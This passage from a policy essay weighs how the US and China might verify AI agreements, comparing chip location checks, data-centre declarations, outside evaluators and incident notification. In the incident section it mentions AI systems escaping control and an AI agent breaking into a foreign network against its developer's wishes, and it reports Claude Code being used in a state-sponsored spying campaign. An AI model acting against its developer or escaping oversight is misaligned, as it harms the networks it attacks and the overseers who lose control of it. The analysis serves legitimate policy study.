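Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In their example, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the one that holds back scores 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even quite poor evidence would be enough. But this result depends on the low score for racing alone. If that score were 9, the rival's restraint would have to be more than 50% likely, and if it were 12, a state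 would race whatever it believed about its rival. The case for imperfect verification therefore works only if both governments believe that winning would be almost as bad as losing.

### Four disclosure options

| Disclosure | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it and for what; chips without the feature | Owners, by disconnecting chips or copying their secret keys |
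| Data-centre declarations | Total computing power and the largest sites | What the chips are doing | Governments, by leaving sites out |
| Outside evaluators | What one model can do | Models the developer holds back, and later improvements | Developers, by submitting a weaker version |
| Incident notification | Accidents and systems that escape control | Incidents nobody noticed | Governments, by staying silent or calling an attack an accident |

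A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is close. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, while one in southern Malaysia could answer much sooner. A non-working replica or a copied serial number couldn't answer. These checks suit American export controls, but they are a poor basis for an exchange between equals. They would cover Huawei's chips only if Huawei agreed, and whoever runs the servers would learn where Chinese customers, possibly including military ones, keep their chips. The checks also wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, which is why the remote-access rule requires checks on customers.

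Declarations of data centres would reveal fewer secrets, but a rival would struggle to refute a false one. ChinaTalk's range for China's total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, so American analysts would find it hard to dispute any figure in that range. They could look for large undeclared sites by their power use. The 33,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 calculations in 100 days would draw roughly 46 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The same run spread over a year would need about 9,000 chips and 13 megawatts, which is much easier to hide. Declarations would therefore do more to slow secret projects than to prevent them.

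Outside evaluators would provide the most direct evidence of capability, especially for the unreleased Chinese models that Washington can't test now. But a Chinese company would be very unlikely to give its best model to an American government body such as CAISI, and testers who held the weights could copy them. If they tested the model through the company's servers instead, they couldn't be sure which model was answering. Detailed scores would also reveal to rivals exactly how close they were, and that knowledge is dangerous in Armstrong's model. A neutral evaluator that reported only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold could reduce both problems.

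Notifying a rival of an incident gives away the least. It is mainly meant to stop a government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, for example when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network against its developer's wishes. But governments may hide accidents that embarrass them. When anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby, officials blamed contaminated meat. Governments also wouldn't report their own operations, such as the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to do 80–90% of the work in the campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations.

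### The American–Chinese channel

Of these options, Washington and Beijing have taken up incident notification. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

The two governments described the talks differently. According to the American account, both sides accepted the term "super intelligence". The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026) shows that China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The difference may matter later, because the two governments can't agree on a red line for superintelligence unless both think it is a real prospect, and many influential people in China doubt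 that it is.

An incident channel can work without inspectors, so it largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Its value depends on what each government reports and how quickly. Reporting an embarrassing accident that the other side hadn't discovered would be a costly signal, since a government that wanted only to look cooperative would have kept quiet. But outsiders may never learn of such a report, because both governments could keep it private.

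### The case against agreements

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI agreements because it intends to cheat and because it is behind. In their view, American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed it. They add that a slowdown would help whichever side was trying to catch up. They see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules to its own advantage.

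Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which Dodge and Hochberg say they edited. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Katzke and Futerman accept much of it for AI in general.

As evidence, Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and the Soviet Union's breaches of nuclear agreements. Technology and trained people from the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s sometimes ended up in weapons programmes, which is a warning for anyone who wants the leader in AI to share discoveries. Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to deny China chips, software, cloud services and skilled people as widely as it can.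 They cite estimates that the American advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

The German case supports their doubts about enforcement but not their point about verification. By their own account, other countries knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspections wouldn't have helped. Katzke and Futerman answer the doubts about enforcement less well than the point about verification. If a ban on superintelligence relies on each side racing when the other does, a cheater with a long enough head start has little to fear.

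If American officials can't count China's chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they also can't tell whether export controls are working. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves call current enforcement leaky. Under a treaty, China would at least have to defend a declared figure, though that figure might be false.

Katzke and Futerman wrote before Dodge and Hochberg, but their example shows where the two sides disagree. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go "as quickly as possible" because they believe a lead in AI is worth a great deal, which puts the score for racing alone above 10. Katzke and Futerman put it at 2 because they think the winner would risk war, loss of control of its system and the end of its democracy. Better chip counts wouldn't settle that disagreement. Most of Dodge and Hochberg's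 objections are also weak against an incident channel, since it doesn't by itself require the United States to slow down or share technology.
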